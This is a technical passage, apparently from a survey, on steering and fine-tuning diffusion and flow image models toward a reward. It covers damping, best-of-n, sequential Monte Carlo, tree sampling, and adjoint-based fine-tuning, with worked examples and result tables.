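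This is compatible with the $1/N$ term in the convergence bound. That rate describes what happens once $N$ is large enough for the draws to cover the endpoints that matter. Until then, each doubling of $N$ widens the range of the draws only slightly. The number of endpoints needed for that coverage can grow exponentially with dimension, as does the constant $C$. Real images may need fewer endpoints than independent Gaussians, since a reward may depend on only a few features of the picture. But with the 1 to 32 endpoints per step used in the ImageNet experiment, a developer cannot rely on the $1/N$ rate.

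### Damping the reward

For Gaussian data, a change of strength over time can correct the bias at no extra cost. Suppose that the endpoint posterior has mean $m(x)$ and variance $v_t$, and that the reward is $-(x-a)^2$. Averaging the exponentiated reward gives

$$V_t(x) = -\frac{\lambda\,(m(x)-a)^2}{1 + 2\lambda v_t} + \text{const}, \qquad \nabla V_t(x) = \frac{-2\lambda\,m'(x)\,(m(x)-a)}{1+2\lambda v_t} .$$

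The numerator of the gradient is the expected one-endpoint estimate. Dividing the strength by the same denominator therefore makes the estimate correct on average. For data with variance $\sigma^2$, this gives the damping schedule of Dandapanthula and Boffi,

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda}{1 + 2\lambda v_t}, \qquad v_t = \frac{\sigma^2(1-t)^2}{(1-t)^2 + t^2\sigma^2} .$$

In the running example, $\lambda_t$ rises from $1/3$ at the start to 1 at the end. At the midpoint, $v_t = \tfrac12$ and $\lambda_t = \tfrac12$, so the one-endpoint estimate at $x=0$ falls from 4 to 2. Its weight is 1 and the base velocity is zero, which gives the exact velocity of 2. The velocity is also exact at every other time and position, so with small enough steps the samples follow the target $\mathcal{N}(\tfrac43,\tfrac13)$.

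No lower constant strength gives both the right mean and the right variance. A strength of 0.44 gives the right mean but a variance of 0.41, and 0.55 gives the right variance but a mean of 1.54. The schedule is also specific to estimates that use one endpoint. With many endpoints, the estimate needs no correction, and damping would reduce the midpoint velocity to 1.33. The schedule also doesn't work for flow map reward guidance, where no single factor can correct both the mean and the spread.

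For other data, the formula is only a guide. In tests on mixtures of Gaussians, Dandapanthula and Boffi found that damping with one endpoint corrected the collapse better than eight endpoints without damping. Damping helped only partly when the reward had two separate peaks.

They then tried damping on FLUX.1-dev, with images of 512 by 512 pixels and three rewards: blueness, brightness inside a circle relative to the rest of the picture, and ImageReward. Undamped steering turned a picture of a fox almost entirely blue, including its fur, while damping kept the fur orange and coloured the sweater and background. For the brightness reward, undamped steering removed a welder from the scene to brighten the circle, and damping kept the welder. The researchers judged that damping reduced reward hacking at least as well as using eight endpoints. Generating an image took 11 to 23 seconds with damping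 and 37 to 76 seconds with eight endpoints.

The evidence is mostly visual, with four images per setting. An image distribution has no single variance, so $\sigma$ has to be tuned, and the experiments used values from 0.05 to 0.15 depending on the prompt. They also rescaled the gradients to unit length and steered for only five of the 28 steps, so the Gaussian derivation does not describe the sampler that was run. Some of the improvement may come from a better overall strength rather than from the schedule, because the comparisons changed both. The damped runs used $\lambda=100$, which the formula reduces at the start to 67, 33 or 18 for $\sigma$ of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15, while the undamped runs used 30, 50 or 100.

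One FLUX test used a prompt for a diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE DINER". The reward came from a vision-language model that judged whether the word "ECLIPSE" was clearly legible. Over 20 images per setting, the average probability of a legible sign was 0.78 without steering, 0.63 with undamped steering and 0.83 with damped steering. Undamped steering thus lowered the reward it was meant to raise, and the gain from damped steering over no steering is within the margin of error. Damping also does not help a sample reach a distant mode, a separate cluster of high-reward images far from where its starting noise leads.

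## Steering by running several samples and selecting

Another way to raise the reward is to run several samples and keep those with high rewards, which can also reach distant modes. Selection uses only the reward's values, so it works even when the reward has no gradient.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-$n$ generates $n$ independent samples and returns the one with the highest reward. Let $F(r)$ be the fraction of base samples whose reward is at most $r$. A sample $x$ wins if the other $n-1$ samples all score lower, which happens with probability $F(r(x))^{n-1}$. If ties have probability zero, the winner therefore has the density

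$$n\,p_1(x)\,F(r(x))^{n-1} .$$

The tilted distribution instead multiplies $p_1(x)$ by $e^{\lambda r(x)}/Z$. The best-of-$n$ factor depends only on a sample's rank, so doubling every reward or changing the strength $\lambda$ has no effect. The number of samples determines how far the best-of-$n$ distribution moves from the base distribution $p_1$, with a KL divergence of exactly $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

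In the running example, best-of-7 comes very close to the target. Its mean reward is −0.80 and its KL divergence is 1.09, compared with −0.78 and 1.10 for the tilted distribution at $\lambda=1$. Best-of-4 has a mean reward of only −1.43. As $n$ grows, the selected sample approaches the best-scoring point, 2, and its variance shrinks towards zero.

*Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) studies a softer version for generative models. Soft best-of-$n$ picks one of the $n$ samples at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$. The parameter $\lambda$ again sets the steering strength, and the distribution of the selected sample converges to the tilted distribution as $n$ grows.

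### Choosing between distant modes

Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that selection can succeed where gradient steering fails completely. Their base distribution has two equally likely modes, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The reward is a constant $-R$ for negative samples and 0 for all others. The tilted distribution puts a share $1/(1+e^{-\lambda R})$ of its samples on the unpenalised side.

The reward is flat on both sides, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump. Every term in the gradient-based estimate is therefore zero, however many endpoints the sampler draws, and the steered flow is identical to the unsteered one. Half of its samples end on each side. If a developer runs it $n$ times and keeps the best sample, that sample is on the bad side only when all $n$ are, so it is on the good side with probability $1-2^{-n}$.

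| Method, with $\lambda R = 3$ | Share on the good side |
|---|---|
| Exact tilted distribution | 95.3% |
| Gradient steering, any number of endpoints | 50% |
| Best-of-4 | 93.8% |
| Best-of-5 | 96.9% |

In a simulation with modes at 5 and −5, gradient steering put 50.2% of samples on the good side and best-of-4 put 93.1% there.

In this example, with modes at ±5, variance 1 and $\lambda R = 3$, the true value gradient for a particle at $x=0$ halfway through the run is about 4.5, not zero, because a small move to the right makes a good endpoint much more likely. The estimate misses this because it differentiates the reward at each endpoint, which doesn't account for endpoints crossing the jump. The gradient-free formula gives more weight to endpoints on the good side, so it can detect the better mode as long as some of its endpoints land there.

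Smooth rewards cause a milder form of the same problem. Late in a run, nearly all the endpoints a state can reach lie in one mode. A one-endpoint estimate therefore depends on the slope of the reward within that mode, and a distant mode contributes almost nothing, however high its reward. But in the exact value function, each mode's influence grows exponentially with its reward, so a high reward can outweigh a small probability of reaching the mode. How badly gradient steering fails depends on the reward. When Dandapanthula and Boffi replaced the flat penalty with a smooth bump on the positive side, gradient steering alone sent more samples to that side.

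Best-of-$n$ corrects the choice of mode without sampling the tilted distribution. If $\lambda R$ is 1 instead of 3, the target puts only 73.1% of samples on the good side, but best-of-4 still puts 93.8% there. The number of runs is therefore a second strength setting, which the developer has to tune together with $\lambda$. If $n$ is too high, best-of-$n$ exploits errors in the reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) describes how this makes performance fall as $n$ increases with language models.

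### The checkerboard test

Dandapanthula and Boffi combined selection with gradient steering on a base model that samples uniformly from the filled squares of a two-dimensional checkerboard. The reward was a smooth bump near the centre, with $\lambda = 10$. They could sample the exact target, so they compared each method's mean reward and total variance (the sum of the variances in the two directions) with the correct values. The best-of-$n$ rows show the results of selecting among steered runs that each use one endpoint per step.

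| Method | Mean reward | Total variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tilted distribution | 0.914 | 0.457 |
| Gradient steering, 1 endpoint | 0.764 | 1.930 |
| Gradient steering, 8 endpoints | 0.804 | 1.397 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.914 | 0.520 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.978 | 0.107 |
| Best-of-4 with damping | 0.920 | 0.429 |

Gradient steering alone leaves too many samples in distant squares, which explains both the low reward and the high variance. Selecting the better of two runs nearly matches the target. Selecting from four overshoots it, but damping the reward corrects most of the excess. These matches required tuning $n$ and the damping against the exact target, which is not available for an image model. Also, matching two summary numbers does not show that the distributions are the same.

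On FLUX, gradient steering added little once the best of several images was selected. In the test with the "ECLIPSE DINER" sign, choosing the best of four unsteered images raised the average probability of a legible sign from 0.78 to 0.89. The best of four images also scored 0.89 with damped steering, but 0.84 with undamped steering. With 16 images to choose from, all three methods scored between 0.90 and 0.91.

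### Sequential Monte Carlo

Best-of-$n$ runs every sample to the end, including those that are clearly going badly halfway through. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) makes the selection during the run. It moves a population of $n$ samples, usually called particles, through time together and repeatedly replaces poor ones with copies of good ones. It needs an estimate $\hat V_t(x)$ of the value function, with $\hat V_1 = \lambda r$ at the end. The procedure is:

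1. Draw $n$ starting states from $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$ and give each the weight $e^{\hat V_0(x)}$.
2. Resample: draw $n$ particles from the population with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights.
3. Move each particle from $x$ to a new state $x'$ with one step of the base model's stochastic sampler.
4. Give each particle the weight $e^{\hat V_{t+h}(x') - \hat V_t(x)}$, the exponential of its change in estimated value, and return to step 2.

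After the last resampling at $t=1$, the particles are the finished samples.

In the running example, the value function halfway through sampling is $-(x-2)^2/2$ plus a constant, so it is 1.5 higher for a particle at 1 than for a particle at 0. If the population has not yet been resampled, the accumulated weights give the particle at 1 about $e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$ times as many copies as the particle at 0.

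The weights along any complete path multiply to

$$e^{\hat V_0(x_0)}\;e^{\hat V_h(x_h)-\hat V_0(x_0)}\cdots e^{\lambda r(x_1)-\hat V_{1-h}(x_{1-h})} = e^{\lambda r(x_1)} .$$

All the intermediate estimates cancel. Resampling turns a particle's weight into an expected number of copies, so it does not change a path's expected share of the population. With infinitely many particles, the finished samples therefore follow the tilted distribution even if $\hat V_t$ is wrong, though a poor estimate makes the sampler less efficient.

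The argument also holds for any amount of sampling noise that preserves the base distribution. SMC selects among starting states as well as later ones, so it avoids the initial-noise bias that affects optimal control. Some noise is still useful, because two copies of a state would otherwise follow the same path to the same sample. *Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025), which adapts SMC to flow models, allows both deterministic and noisy steps.

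### Why the weights degenerate

With a finite population, a few particles can hold almost all the weight. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

$$\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} ,$$

which equals $n$ when all weights are equal and 1 when a single particle holds all the weight. In the running example, weighting finished base samples by $e^{r(x)}$ gives an effective sample size of about 26% of $n$. For ten independent copies of the example with their rewards summed, the fraction is $0.2565^{10}$, or about one in 810,000. A population of a thousand would then typically consist of one dominant sample and 999 with negligible weight.

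Selecting during the run spreads this burden over many steps, but it relies on good early value estimates. Suppose the sampler scores the posterior mean, as DPS does. The values of the particles at 0 and 1 then differ by 3 instead of 1.5, so the particle at 1 gets 20 times as many copies as the particle at 0, instead of 4.5 times. Later weights would correct this error in an infinite population, but in a population of four the particle at 0 has probably gone, and reweighting can't restore it. Each round of resampling also drops some particles, so the finished samples may all descend from one early particle and resemble each other. Many samplers therefore resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold such as $n/2$.

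### Feynman–Kac steering

*A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) groups earlier SMC methods for diffusion models under the name Feynman–Kac steering. Any weights are allowed if their product along a path is $e^{\lambda r}$. For example, each weight can depend on the highest value estimate the particle has reached so far, instead of the change in value, with the last weight set so that the product is still $e^{\lambda r}$. This favours particles with high value estimates more heavily. On Stable Diffusion 2.1 with four particles, it gave an average GenEval score of 0.616, against 0.578 for weights based on the change in value, but it can reduce diversity.

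The text-to-image experiments used ImageReward as the reward and estimated the value as the reward of the posterior mean. The sampler used $\lambda = 10$ and resampled only five times in 100 steps, because a particle changes little from one step to the next. The main comparison was with SDXL, a larger model that other researchers had fine-tuned on human preferences. For runs with four samples or particles, the scores are for the highest-reward image.

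| Model | Sampling | GenEval | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (0.87 billion parameters) | 1 sample | 0.510 | 0.37 | 0.253 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | best-of-4 | 0.617 | 0.89 | 0.263 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Feynman–Kac, 4 particles | 0.629 | 1.01 | 0.268 |
| SDXL (2.6 billion parameters) | best-of-4 | 0.635 | 1.24 | 0.296 |
| SDXL, fine-tuned | 1 sample | 0.581 | 0.86 | 0.296 |
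| SDXL, fine-tuned | Feynman–Kac, 4 particles | 0.676 | 1.20 | 0.317 |

With four samples to the larger fine-tuned SDXL's one, the small steered model scores higher on GenEval and on ImageReward, the reward used for steering, but lower on HPSv2. About nine tenths of its gain on GenEval comes from generating four images and picking one, since best-of-4 alone scores 0.617. When both models get four particles, the fine-tuned SDXL is ahead on all three metrics. The paper's claim that the small model is faster depends on running it on two GPUs, where it took 9.1 seconds, compared with 11.5 seconds for a single SDXL sample on one GPU. On one GPU, the small model took 17.4 seconds.

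Resampling made a much larger difference when good samples were rare. In a red-teaming test, Singhal and colleagues steered MDLM, a diffusion model that generates text by filling in masked words, towards toxic language. Text is discrete, so the usual gradient steering does not apply. The steering classifier labelled 0.3% of unsteered outputs toxic, compared with 3.7% for best-of-8 and 53.4% for resampling with eight particles. Estimating each particle's value from 16 possible endpoints instead of four raised the share to 64.7%. A second classifier, not used for steering, labelled 51.7% of those outputs toxic.

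Particles in one population can share ancestors, so they are not independent samples. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, Singhal and colleagues measured the average squared distance between the four finished images in CLIP's feature space. It was 0.318 for independent samples, 0.164 with steering at $\lambda=1$ and 0.087 at $\lambda=10$. A stronger tilt narrows the target itself, but shared ancestry probably explains part of the fall. A user who wants varied images can run several separate populations.

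### Reusing finished runs in a tree

SMC chooses among early states when its value estimates are least reliable, and it discards what it learns from the finished samples. Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, feed the final rewards back to the early states. Their method stores past runs in a tree whose nodes are noisy states and whose branches are random sampling steps. Each new run has four stages:

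1. Starting at the root, choose among a node's stored children at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\hat V}$, and continue downwards.
2. On reaching a node with room for another child, create one with a random step of the base model. Nodes that runs visit often may have more children.
3. Continue with the base model to a finished sample, and add the whole path to the tree.
4. Compute the sample's reward and update the nodes above it, setting $e^{\hat V}$ at each node to the average of $e^{\hat V}$ over its children.

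The update uses the same identity as soft Q-learning, so the early estimates come from actual rewards and improve with every run. Jain and colleagues prove that, for a bounded reward, the samples converge to the tilted distribution as the number of runs grows.

The experiments used a classifier to steer an unconditional model towards one class of handwritten digits or small photographs. The method matched the FID of the best competing method with up to ten times less compute. The SMC methods often collapsed onto a few kinds of image, with high rewards and low diversity.

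A search version always follows the most promising branch, giving a bonus to branches it has rarely tried. On text-to-image prompts, it matched best-of-$n$ with as little as a fifth of the compute. When the reward was a predictor of aesthetic quality, Feynman–Kac steering reached higher scores but visibly over-optimised the images, while tree search kept them faithful to the prompt. Jain and colleagues suggest that averaging over children protects the search from over-optimisation, because a high reward at a very improbable image adds little to the average.

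The tree has to grow one run at a time, so the method is harder to parallelise than SMC. Once the tree is built, drawing samples from it requires no further network evaluations, but drawing many more samples than it contains will produce repeats. In high dimensions, the search also depends on the pretrained model to propose sensible branches.

### Moving the population with a gradient

A population can also use gradients to move towards high rewards before selection. If particles move with a steered step whose density is $q(x' \mid x)$ instead of the base step's $p(x' \mid x)$, their weights must include the ratio of the two:

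$$w = \frac{p(x' \mid x)}{q(x' \mid x)}\,e^{\hat V_{t+h}(x') - \hat V_t(x)} .$$

This correction keeps the sampler exact in the limit of infinitely many particles, even when the gradient is only approximate. With the exact value function, the best proposal is $q(x' \mid x) = p(x' \mid x)\,e^{V_{t+h}(x')-V_t(x)}$, which is the h-transform. All later weights then equal 1, so no selection is needed.

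Singhal and colleagues tested gradient steering combined with multiple particles on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The base model scored 0.44 on GenEval, gradient steering alone 0.45, four particles without gradients 0.54, and four particles with gradients 0.56. Each four-particle run took 55 seconds with gradients and 8.1 seconds without them.

#### Flow Map Trajectory Tilting

Flow Map Trajectory Tilting, by Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, takes its gradient from a deterministic flow map $X_{t,1}$. It steers each particle with the gradient of

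$$t\,\lambda\,r\big(X_{t,1}(x)\big) ,$$

a score that rises from zero at the start to the full scaled reward at the end. This is not the value function, so the steered particles alone do not follow the tilted distribution.

The weights that correct this have a simple form. They have to account for how the score changes along the base model's flow. The flow map predicts the same endpoint from every point on a noiseless trajectory, so the only thing that changes there is the factor $t$. This leaves a total weight of

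$$\exp\Big(\int_0^1 \lambda\,r\big(X_{s,1}(x_s)\big)\,ds\Big) ,$$

which depends only on the average reward that the flow map predicted during the run. With these weights, SMC converges to the tilted distribution as the population grows, although a flow map cannot represent the endpoint posterior.

The text-to-image experiments kept the highest-weighted particles instead of resampling at random. This turns the method into a search for high rewards, so the convergence result does not apply. With a flow map distilled from FLUX.1-dev, the method scored 0.79 on GenEval using 1,400 function evaluations. Huang and colleagues list it at 0.77 in their comparison. The best search without gradients scored 0.76 with 1,280 evaluations, and best-of-$n$ scored 0.73 with 128. Replacing the flow map with the posterior mean lowered the method's score to 0.75. Sabour and colleagues attribute the small differences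 to FLUX's earlier training on human preferences, which leaves less for steering to improve.

#### Learning where to send the particles

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, argue that ordinary SMC uses the reward too late. It moves the particles with the base model before selecting among them, so when high-reward paths are rare, most particles are already on low-reward paths by the time it selects. Their method learns a twisting function that shifts the sampler's step probabilities towards states likely to lead to high reward. The ideal twisting function is $e^{V_t}$.

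Learning the twisting function directly from a population's weights runs into degeneracy again, because a few particles dominate the training data. The method therefore approaches the target in stages. Each stage uses the distribution over paths that is closest to the target within a fixed KL divergence of the current sampler. Raising the current weights to a power $\beta$ between 0 and 1 gives this distribution. The method then trains the twisting function to make the reweighted paths as likely as possible, and repeats with the improved sampler.

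At the first stage, the particles still follow the base model, so the reweighting is the same as tilting with strength $\beta\lambda$. In the ten-copy example, $\beta = 0.1$ raises the effective sample size from 1/810,000 of the population to about a third, which is enough to learn from.

Wang and colleagues report that their method does better on the main alignment objectives than other inference-time methods with the same sampling budget, for both text and image generation. They also report a trade-off between quality and diversity. The generative network stays fixed, but the twisting function needs training for each reward, so the method loses part of steering's advantage over fine-tuning.

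## Fine-tuning by regression along the model's own trajectories

In fine-tuning, a student network starts as a copy of the base model and learns the corrected velocity once. The natural way to train the student would be regression, as for the base model, but the regression target is unknown because we have neither samples from $p^*$ nor the exact value gradient. In 2024, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues introduced Adjoint Matching, which builds a usable regression target from the student's own sampling runs.

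### The trouble with differentiating the sampler

The control problem suggests a more direct method, which is to simulate the student, compute the reward minus the cost of control, and follow the gradient of that objective with respect to the weights. But in a run of 40 steps, the gradient has to pass back through 40 chained network evaluations. The discrete adjoint method stores the whole computation, which takes a huge amount of memory. The continuous adjoint method solves a second differential equation backwards in time to track how sensitive the objective is to each intermediate state. The two methods' gradients converge as the steps get shorter. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues note that many researchers have found these methods unstable, because the objective is highly non-convex in the weights.

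Two popular shortcuts differentiate only part of the run. ReFL, which Xu and co-workers published with ImageReward in 2023, picks a random late step, predicts the clean image from it, and passes the reward's gradient back through that step alone. DRaFT-$K$, by Clark and co-workers, finishes the run and passes the gradient back through the last $K$ steps. Neither method targets the tilted distribution. DRaFT optimises the reward alone, so the developer must stop training before the images deteriorate.

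Earlier regression methods reweighted simulated runs to imitate runs of the optimal sampler. As in Sequential Monte Carlo, the weights degenerate in high dimensions, so these methods are impractical for image models.

### The Adjoint Matching loop

Let $\hat b_t$ be the student's velocity and $a_t(x) = 2b_t(x) - x/t$ the drift of the base model's memoryless sampler. Each training iteration has four parts:

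1. Simulate the student from fresh noise with the memoryless schedule, and store the states:
$$X_{t+h} = X_t + h\Big(2\hat b_t(X_t) - \frac{X_t}{t}\Big) + \sigma_t\sqrt h\,\varepsilon .$$
2. Compute the reward's gradient at the finished sample, $g_1 = \lambda\nabla r(X_1)$.
3. Carry this vector back along the stored states, through the base model only:
$$g_{t-h} = g_t + h\,\nabla a_t(X_t)^\top g_t .$$
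4. Treat the states and the vectors $g_t$ as constants, and take a gradient step in the student's weights on
$$\sum_t \Big\| \frac{2}{\sigma_t}\big(\hat b_t(X_t) - b_t(X_t)\big) - \sigma_t\,g_t \Big\|^2 .$$

The vector $g_t$ is the lean adjoint, which the original paper defines with the opposite sign because it uses costs instead of rewards. Part 4 regresses the difference between the student's velocity and the base velocity onto $\tfrac{\sigma_t^2}{2} g_t$, which has the same form as the exact correction with $g_t$ in place of $\nabla V_t$. Part 3 needs one backward pass through the base network per step, but keeps only one step's computation in memory at a time. Since $\sigma_t$ is infinite at the start of a run, an implementation has to shift the schedule slightly.

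In the running example the base drift is linear, so $g_t$ has a closed form:

$$g_t = \frac{t}{(1-t)^2+t^2}\,(4 - 2X_1) .$$

The first factor is 1 at the midpoint. Before training, the student equals the base model, so its runs that pass through $x=0$ at the midpoint have endpoints that follow $\mathcal{N}(0,\tfrac12)$, and the average target over these runs is 4. Once the student is optimal, the endpoints of runs through the same point follow $\mathcal{N}(1,\tfrac14)$, and the average target is 2, which is the true value gradient.

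The starting value of 4 is the same overestimate that DPS and one-endpoint steering give. Adjoint Matching also uses a single endpoint per run, but as the student improves, its runs end where the reward is flatter, and the target shrinks. A steering method with a fixed base model doesn't have this feedback.

### Why the base model is enough

The exact sensitivity of the objective to a state depends on the student as well as on the base model. Write the student's control as $u_t = \tfrac{2}{\sigma_t}(\hat b_t - b_t)$, and let $A_t$ be the gradient, with respect to $X_t$, of the final reward minus the remaining cost of control. It starts from the same endpoint value as $g_t$ and satisfies

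$$\frac{dA_t}{dt} = -\nabla a_t^\top A_t - \nabla u_t^\top\big(\sigma_t A_t - u_t\big) .$$

Regressing $u_t$ onto $\sigma_t A_t$ gives the same weight updates as the continuous adjoint method. The new step is to delete the last term. A least-squares fit equals the average of its targets, so at the optimum $u_t(x)$ is the average of $\sigma_t A_t over all runs through $x$. The bracket therefore averages to zero there, and it still does after being multiplied by $\nabla u_t$, which depends only on the state. Deleting the term leaves the lean adjoint, which can be computed without differentiating the student.

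The running example shows what the deleted term contains. Suppose the student is optimal and we nudge a particle at $x = 0$ slightly to the right at the midpoint. Its endpoint moves half as far as it would under the base model, because the student pushes less. The average slope of the reward at the endpoints is 2, so the reward contributes 1 to the sensitivity. The smaller push also reduces the control cost, which adds another 1, for a total of 2. The lean adjoint omits both effects and gives the same value directly from the base model.

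The gradient-based formula for $\nabla V_t$ gives the same result. It weights base runs by their exponentiated reward. An optimal student already generates runs in those proportions, so its runs need no weights.

#### Why no other student satisfies the equations

A student is at a critical point if no small change to its velocity alters the expected loss to first order. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that the only critical point of Adjoint Matching is the optimal control. At any critical point, the student's control equals the average of $\sigma_t g_t$ over the student's runs through each state. The deleted terms then average to zero for this student too, so its control also equals the average of $\sigma_t A_t$, which is $\sigma_t$ times the gradient of its own expected objective. An objective with this property solves the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation with the endpoint value $\lambda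 r$. The only solution is $V_t$, so the student is optimal.

The deleted terms do not average to zero away from the optimum, so Adjoint Matching updates the model differently from the adjoint methods during training, although both lead to the same optimum.

### What the theorem does not promise

The proof assumes the student can be any function, but a real student has finitely many weights, so its training can stall where a more flexible network could still lower the loss. Domingo-Enrich and Han (2026), in *Adjoint Matching through the Lens of the Stochastic Maximum Principle*, describe the original derivation as heuristic and replace it with one based on a classical optimality condition from control theory. Their result still requires smooth drifts and rewards and a unique solution of the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. They do not give guarantees for particular classes of networks.

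Their derivation shows that each training step carries out a gradual version of the method of successive approximations, which simulates the current control, computes sensitivities backwards, and then uses them to update the control. For deterministic systems, this method can diverge if the updates are too large.

This risk appears in the running example if we complete each regression before simulating new runs. At $x=0$ and the midpoint, the average target goes from 4 to 1.47, then 2.13, then 1.98, and settles at 2. At $\lambda=10$ the correct value is 3.6, but the sequence begins 40, 0.002, 14.7, 0.6. The first student's correction is so large that all its endpoints land near 2, where the reward is flat, so the next student learns almost no correction. Adjoint Matching takes only one gradient step per batch of runs, which damps these swings. Domingo-Enrich and Han also point to trust-region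 variants, which limit how far each update can move the student.

Carrying a vector back through a deep network many times could also make it explode. Domingo-Enrich, Du and Albergo (2026), in *A unified perspective on fine-tuning and sampling with diffusion and flow models*, prove a bound on this growth for single-peaked base distributions whose log density curves at least as strongly as a standard normal's. The lean adjoint is then at most $t/((1-t)^2+t^2)$ times as long as the reward's gradient. This factor never exceeds 1.21 and falls to zero at the start of the run. Real image distributions have many peaks, so the assumption doesn't hold everywhere. The researchers argue that runs spend most of their time near one peak, where it holds approximately, and that this explains why the lean adjoint shrinks in practice.

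### The original results

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues compared Adjoint Matching with other methods, using the same text-to-image flow model and reward (ImageReward) as in their test of noise schedules. They trained each method for roughly the same time and tested it on 1,000 prompts. ClipScore measures how well images match their prompts, and HPSv2 is a score that was not used in training. Diversity is the average distance between images for the same prompt in the feature space of a perceptual model. The scores below are for sampling without noise.

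| Fine-tuning method | ClipScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.32 | 17.89 | 56.53 |
| ReFL | 30.06 | 23.06 | 32.69 |
| DRaFT-1 | 30.95 | 24.37 | 27.39 |
| DRaFT-40 | 30.07 | 24.06 | 36.53 |
| Discrete adjoint, $\lambda = 12{,}500$ | 29.28 | 19.73 | 53.36 |
| Continuous adjoint, $\lambda = 12{,}500$ | 29.49 | 21.34 | 48.41 |
| Adjoint Matching, $\lambda = 1{,}000$ | 31.41 | 23.29 | 43.10 |
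| Adjoint Matching, $\lambda = 12{,}500$ | 31.65 | 24.49 | 37.24 |

At the higher strength, Adjoint Matching does as well as DRaFT-1 on HPSv2 and keeps noticeably more diversity, although it still loses about a third of the base model's. The other two adjoint methods solve the same control problem but gain much less reward in the same time, which is good evidence for the lean adjoint. DRaFT-40, which differentiates through the entire run, comes closer to Adjoint Matching. Its diversity is almost the same, and it falls behind mainly on ClipScore. But DRaFT-40 is less robust. With memoryless noise at sampling time, its HPSv2 score drops to 19.98, compared with 24.95 for Adjoint Matching.

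These scores cannot show whether the student reached the tilted distribution. At $\lambda = 12{,}500$, a gain of 0.01 in ImageReward offsets an increase of 125 in KL divergence, so the exact target is probably much narrower than the student's distribution of images. Raising $\lambda$ from 2,500 to 12,500 changed HPSv2 only from 24.12 to 24.49. Limited training, as well as the KL penalty, seems to have kept the images varied.

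### VGG-Flow: learning the value gradient alongside the student

VGG-Flow, the method of *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment*, trains a second network $G_t(x)$ to output the value gradient, and regresses the student's departure from the base velocity onto it. It avoids noisy sampling by solving a relaxed problem, the same noiseless one that Mammadov and colleagues study. In this problem the best correction to the velocity is the value gradient itself, with no further multiplier. Differentiating the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation gives the condition that $G_t$ has to satisfy:

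$$\partial_t G_t + \nabla G_t^\top\,(b_t + G_t) + \nabla b_t^\top G_t = 0, \qquad G_1 = \lambda\nabla r .$$

The first two terms are the rate at which $G_t$ changes along a corrected trajectory, so the equation makes $G_t$ evolve like a noiseless lean adjoint with drift $b_t$. VGG-Flow penalises violations of the equation at the states the student visits, and any mismatch at the endpoint, instead of carrying a vector back along each run. To speed up training, $G_t$ starts from the reward's gradient at the clean image predicted by one Euler step, and the network learns only a correction to it.

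The relaxed problem gives up the tilted distribution. As in the running example, even a perfectly trained student can be too concentrated.

In the experiments, though, VGG-Flow kept more diversity than most of the methods it was compared with. Each experiment fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on a single reward for 400 updates.

| Method | Aesthetic reward | Diversity | HPSv2 reward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
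| Base model | 5.99 | 23.1 | 0.280 | 22.4 |
| ReFL | 10.00 | 5.6 | 0.387 | 14.1 |
| DRaFT | 9.54 | 7.8 | 0.376 | 15.1 |
| Adjoint Matching | 6.87 | 22.3 | 0.359 | 14.1 |
| VGG-Flow | 8.24 | 22.1 | 0.386 | 18.4 |

On the aesthetic reward, VGG-Flow's gain was more than twice Adjoint Matching's, at nearly the same diversity. On HPSv2, it matched ReFL's reward and produced more varied images. Adjoint Matching did worse here than in its original test, with no more diversity than ReFL and less reward. A fixed number of updates favours methods that learn fast, so the table compares the fine-tuned models partway through training, before they reach their final distributions. That may be why a method with an over-concentrated optimum can produce images that look so varied.

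### Running the adjoint without noise

In *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) simulate the student without noise but still carry the reward's gradient back through the base velocity. They then regress the student's departure from that velocity onto the result. They state that this does not produce the tilted distribution, but training avoids the extremely large noise at the start of a memoryless run.

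They make two changes. First, they truncate the computation, carrying the gradient back through only the last few steps and computing the loss only there. Second, they replace the squared penalty on the correction with a penalty of higher power $p$. The best correction then keeps the direction of the lean adjoint, but its length grows only as the adjoint's length to the power $1/(p-1)$. With $p=6$, an adjoint 32 times as long gives a correction only twice as long, so a few steps with large gradients no longer dominate.

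The main test fine-tuned FLUX.2-Klein, a 4-billion-parameter text-to-image model, on HPSv2 with 20 sampling steps. Coverage measures how much of the base model's distribution the student still reaches.

| Method | HPSv2 | Coverage | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.290 | – | – |
| DRaFT-1 | 0.458 | 0.080 | 24.7 |
| ReFL | 0.466 | 0.047 | 24.1 |
| All 20 steps, squared penalty | 0.382 | 0.262 | 345.5 |
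| Last step, squared penalty | 0.413 | 0.376 | 32.2 |
| Last step, sixth power | 0.470 | 0.139 | 32.2 |
| Last 3 steps, sixth power | 0.422 | 0.396 | 65.3 |

Truncating to one step made each update more than ten times faster and improved both reward and coverage. With a single step, the gradient hardly propagates backwards, so the method is close to DRaFT-1, but it regresses onto a finite target, while DRaFT-1 keeps pushing the reward up throughout training. This difference probably explains why the truncated versions cover more of the base distribution.

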